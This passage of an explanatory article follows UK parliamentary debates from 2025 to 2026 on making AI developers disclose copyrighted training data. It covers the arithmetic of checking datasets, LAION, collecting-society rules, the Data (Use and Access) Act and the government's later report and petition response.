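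Freyberg had also co-signed Amendment 57, on a "smart fund", which peers debated later that day. It concerned copies people make for their own use, such as a photograph of an artwork, not AI training. Lord Bassam of Brighton, the Labour peer who moved it, had voted against Kidron's amendment. In Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Bassam of Brighton contributions*, he describes manufacturers making a small one-off payment for each device they sell. In Spain the charge on a €909 smartphone was 0.12% of the price, and a UK scheme might raise £250 million to £300 million a year for artists and cultural projects. The amendment, however, proposed an annual levy "when online digital content is accessed or stored". Vallance said that officials were already meeting campaigners to gather evidence, and Bassam withdrew the amendment.

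## May 2025 to December 2026: whether disclosure is feasible, and what followed

Before the bill returned to the Lords on 12 May 2025, the Commons removed all of Kidron's clauses and instead required ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report, which Kidron called "toothless". Peers sent back a new disclosure amendment, the Commons rejected it, and the two Houses repeated this for a month. On 11 June the government's chief whip complained that four rounds of ping-pong had taken nine and a half hours, more than a fifth of the time the Lords had spent on the whole bill.

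The amendments became narrower partly because of the Commons' "financial privilege", its final say over taxes and public spending. When the Commons rejects a Lords amendment on this ground, peers by convention do not insist on it but may propose something different. A regulator costs public money, so peers conceded most on enforcement. Kidron's amendment of 12 May would have required ministers to nominate a body to enforce the rules. Her 2 June amendment left enforcement to the government's discretion, and the last version, on 11 June, relied on copyright owners to sue.

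Kidron's May amendment, 49B, gave ministers 12 months to make regulations. She said the regulations would let copyright holders see who took their work, what was taken, when and why. The amendment also made separate provision for small firms and for UK-headquartered AI companies. This won over Viscount Camrose, who had declined to support the January version.

### A billion works at one second each

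Freyberg spent most of his speech on 12 May replying to Lord Tarassenko, an AI researcher who founded the healthcare company Oxehealth. In the transcript published by Westminster Brief, Tarassenko called the amendment's transparency requirements unworkable. He said that training on pirated books or paywalled material was clearly illegal, but his objection concerned the open web. The UK has no copyright register, and a work's author does not always own the rights. Even if a developer could establish the copyright status of each item in one second, he said, checking a typical training set of a billion items would take 31 years and eight months.

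His arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the developer checks one item at a time. Software can run many checks at once, which changes the result completely:

| Items to check, at one second each | One at a time | 1,000 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 116 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 billion | 31 years 8 months | 11.6 days |
| 5 billion | 158 years | 58 days |

The first row is Tarassenko's example of a smaller model built by a British developer. He assumed that a model a hundred times smaller would need a hundredth of the data, and said that the checks would still take a third of a year, which was unworkable. A developer running a thousand checks in parallel would finish in an afternoon.

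The missing register is a much bigger problem than the time checking takes. A program can check a billion records quickly only if the records exist. Otherwise a person has to find out who took a photograph and whether they sold the rights. Tarassenko was right to call one second a generous assumption. At ten minutes per work, one person working 1,700 hours a year could check about 10,000 works, so a billion would take roughly 98,000 years of labour.

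Freyberg answered that the technology companies' claims had been "thoroughly debunked". He cited LAION, which he said already documented more than five billion images in detail. He added that companies ran services that searched it for particular rights holders' pictures.

LAION is a German non-profit that publishes datasets for training AI. Its largest, LAION-5B, gives each picture's web address, caption and details such as width and height. It does not contain the pictures, which developers download from the addresses. The dataset is therefore a list of what a developer would copy, and it shows that it is possible to compile and search such a list for billions of items. But it has no field for the copyright owner, so it does not solve the problem that Tarassenko described.

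Whether that matters depends on what a developer has to disclose. Suppose the illustrator asks a company whether it used the pictures on her website. The company can search its records for her web address and send her the matching entries. It does not need to know who owns the pictures, because she already knows. To find copies on her clients' pages, she could submit a picture and have the company search for matches. The company would have to identify owners only if it wanted to ask their permission before training, or if the law required it to list copyright works separately from everything else.

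Tarassenko's calculation is therefore a stronger objection to licensing every work individually than to disclosure. Amendment 49B left the details to regulations, which ministers could have written to avoid the problem he raised. A search service would also have let companies keep their complete lists confidential, addressing the concern about trade secrets that Freyberg had tried to meet in January.

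Baroness Jones, replying for the government, understood the amendment to require a mechanism for identifying individual works. She doubted this was possible when much online material lacks clear metadata, the embedded information that can name a picture's creator. Missing metadata is a difficulty for an artist whose work circulates without her name, but it does not prevent a company from recording where it found a file.

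LAION is still limited evidence for Freyberg's claim. He said it showed that companies practised transparency "when it suits corporate interests", but LAION is a non-profit that published its dataset for others to use. The dataset is not evidence that a commercial developer kept similar records for material it bought, scanned or collected years ago. Web addresses are also not permanent, since an owner can move or replace a picture. A duty to keep records from a fixed date would be much easier to meet than a duty to reconstruct old ones.

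The two sides' positions had changed little in the evidence gathered for the UK Government's March 2026 report on AI and copyright. Developers told officials that a single item can contain several works with different owners, and that they do not train on everything they collect. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, said automated disclosure of individual works would be inaccurate without manual checking, which its members could not afford. But Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, said that in its experience documentation was not an undue burden when people had suitable tools, and that well-documented datasets were the most downloaded.

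Hugging Face's evidence mainly concerns descriptions of whole datasets, so it supports something like the EU's summary better than the work-by-work answers Freyberg wanted. The Startup Coalition's objection is strongest where a company must identify each work. Neither deals directly with the simpler option of keeping a searchable log of web addresses and files.

Tarassenko and Freyberg also disagreed about who would bear the cost. Tarassenko cited a JL Partners poll of 500 British AI developers and investors, in which 66% said that projects would move abroad if UK data laws were more restrictive than those elsewhere. The question covered data laws in general, so the answers do not show how many respondents would expect this from disclosure rules alone. Freyberg called the idea that the amendment would hurt start-ups and spare American giants "entirely backwards". He argued that transparency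 would level the playing field, but he offered no figures. Record-keeping usually takes a larger share of a small firm's income than of a large one's, so the amendment's separate provision for small firms answered the concern about start-ups better than his argument did.

Jones made one concession that helped Freyberg's wider case. She told peers, "we are not saying that the copyright laws are broken", and described the main problem as enforcement, whereas Lord Vallance had said in December that it was unclear what rights copyright owners had. She agreed that transparency would help but said it would not be enough for small creators seeking redress through the courts.

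### American states and collecting societies

In his speech of 2 June, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*, Freyberg said that 31 US states had passed AI laws and that states had introduced 550 more bills that year. He said this showed they understood that transparency "does not stifle innovation". Republicans in the House of Representatives wanted to block such laws for ten years, but the US Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 a month later.

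The comparison was too broad, because his count included AI laws of every kind and most had nothing to do with training data. The number of laws is also weak evidence of whether they help or hinder innovation. California would have been a better example, because in 2024 it had passed a law specifically on disclosing training data. The law took effect in January 2026, seven months after the speech. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including their sources and owners, whether they contain copyright material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. Developers do not have to provide information about web crawlers or list individual works, so the illustrator could learn that a company had used a large collection of online images, but not whether hers were among them.

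Freyberg also told peers that Kidron's latest amendment involved "no new law, no regulatory burden". But it would have changed the law by requiring companies to disclose what they had used, and complying would have taken some work. His claims that it left existing copyright rules unchanged and preserved the government's consultation were more defensible. He presented the government's complete discretion over enforcement as an advantage, although enforcement had been the largest addition to the January package.

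Nine days later, Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer and crossbencher, proposed an amendment to the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act itself. AI firms would have had to state publicly which copyright works they had used, except those they had licensed, and how they had obtained them. Berkeley hoped that firms would buy licences to avoid the publicity. Copyright owners would have enforced the duty by suing, so the government would not have had to pay for a regulator. Freyberg called the amendment "modest" but "a line in the sand", according to Westminster Brief's transcript for 11 June.

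This version had an obvious weakness by Freyberg's own standards. In December he had argued that individual artists could not get redress through the courts, yet if a company published nothing, the illustrator would have had to go to court to find out whether she had a claim.

Freyberg now argued that the amendment extended an existing rule. He said Regulation 16 of the UK's rules on collecting societies already required copyright users to tell those societies which works they used. A radio station with a music licence, for example, reports the songs it has played so that the society knows whom to pay. He called this a "proven principle" and wanted it to apply to AI companies too.

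Regulation 16 of *The Collective Management of Copyright (EU Directive) Regulations 2016* does impose such a duty, but its scope is limited. A user must supply relevant information "at its disposal" that a society needs to collect money and distribute it to rights holders. The user must do so in a format and by a time that the two sides have agreed or that is set in advance. This suits a radio station that already has a licence much better than an AI company that has never contacted DACS.

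The wording does not expressly limit the duty to licence holders. *The Collective Management of Copyright (EU Directive) Regulations 2016* define a user as anyone, other than a consumer, who carries out acts that require authorisation from, or payment to, a rights holder. A company that copied DACS members' pictures in the UK without permission could arguably meet that definition. But it could reply that an exception covered the copying, or that the copying took place in the United States and did not need authorisation under UK law. DACS would have to resolve the main copyright dispute before showing that the company owed it any information.

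Official guidance also links the duty to licensing. The Intellectual Property Office's *Guidance on the Collective Management of Copyright (EU Directive) Regulations 2016* (2016) says the government expected contracts between users and societies to set the terms for supplying data. Its diagram of a licence's life places the duty after the parties have agreed the licence. The guidance suggests that the government did not design Regulation 16 to uncover unlicensed use, but it is not a statement of the law, so it does not rule out the broader reading.

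Regulation 16 in practice makes licensed users report to a collecting society, whereas Berkeley's amendment would have exempted licensed works and made companies report their unlicensed use publicly. Freyberg's analogy supports the idea that people who use copyright works can reasonably keep records of them, but not his claim that the amendment would "simply extend" an existing duty.

The guidance also cast some doubt on how well proven the principle was. It warned that societies may be reluctant to enforce the supply of data for fear of damaging a business relationship, and it promised meetings to discuss voluntary standards. But it offered a useful model for proportionate disclosure, in which societies should ask only for reasonable and necessary information, taking into account the situation of smaller firms.

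### What the Act required

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law eight days after that debate without Berkeley's amendment or any other duty on AI companies to disclose their training data. Its provisions on AI and copyright apply only to the government. Ministers had to publish:

- a progress statement within six months;
- an economic impact assessment of the options in the consultation;
- a report on the use of copyright works in AI development within nine months.

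Section 136 of the Act sets out what the report had to cover. Ministers had to consider and make proposals on how developers disclose which works they use and how they obtain them. They had to do the same for technical standards, licensing, access to data and enforcement, including enforcement by a regulator. The proposals had to address AI systems developed outside the UK. The Act did not require the proposals to include legislation, and it set no deadline for putting them into effect.

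Peers had obtained some concessions. In May, Jones had offered a report on four subjects within 12 months, but the Act required one on five subjects within nine months, together with the progress statement. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026), an article on the intellectual property blog IPKat, described the report as part of a compromise over transparency. These deadlines covered the government's reporting, whereas Kidron and Freyberg had wanted a timetable for regulations.

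### The end of the preferred opt-out

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the government published its progress statement on 15 December 2025. The report and impact assessment followed on 18 March 2026, the last day the Act allowed. In the report, ministers announced that a broad exception with an opt-out was no longer their preferred policy. They cited opposition to it, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. Jones had already told peers in May 2025 that the government would concentrate on what worked "rather than any preferred option", so the announcement formally confirmed a retreat that had begun during ping-pong.

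In March 2026 ministers dropped the opt-out, which Freyberg had opposed since December 2024, but they did less to meet his demand for disclosure. He had asked Vallance in January 2025 to confirm that transparency did not depend on the opt-out. Ministers kept transparency as an aim but did not propose a legal duty. They said they would monitor other countries' rules and work with industry and other experts on best practice, which would inform any future legislation.

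More than 90% of respondents to the consultation question on disclosure thought developers should reveal their sources. Creative organisations had distributed template answers that many people used or adapted, so the figure is poor evidence of wider public opinion. Technology companies also supported greater transparency, but they wanted it to be high-level and led by industry. Officials brought both sides together in a technical working group in late 2025, but its members could not agree on how detailed the information should be.

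The report also reopened the question behind Freyberg's own amendment, whether commercial research could benefit from a copyright exception. Ministers now said they would gather evidence on alternatives, including a new exception for science and research. They had not decided its terms, but suggested that it could help researchers adapt existing models and might lead to commercial products, and that it could exclude models that generate work competing with the originals. Such an exception might therefore allow some commercial research while still requiring the maker of an image generator to get a licence.

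Freyberg's membership of the Lords ended on 29 April 2026, six weeks after the report came out. That day, Parliament's website published Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a statutory duty to disclose copyright works used in training, in enough detail for creators to identify their own work. This was close to what Freyberg had sought. The petition passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response but was still far short of the 100,000 at which Parliament considers a debate.

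The government replied on 27 August that it was reviewing ways for creators to control their work online. This included best practice on disclosing what goes into a model, which the government calls "input transparency". It was asking what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. Ministers had not ruled out the statutory duty and said the review would inform their decision.

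After a reorganisation of government departments, Dame Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee responsible for culture and media, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray, on 13 October. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked who was now responsible for the policy, when the government would publish its review, including the work on input transparency, and what it was doing to support collective licensing for smaller and independent creators. She requested answers by 30 October, but the minister does not appear to have published a reply by early December.
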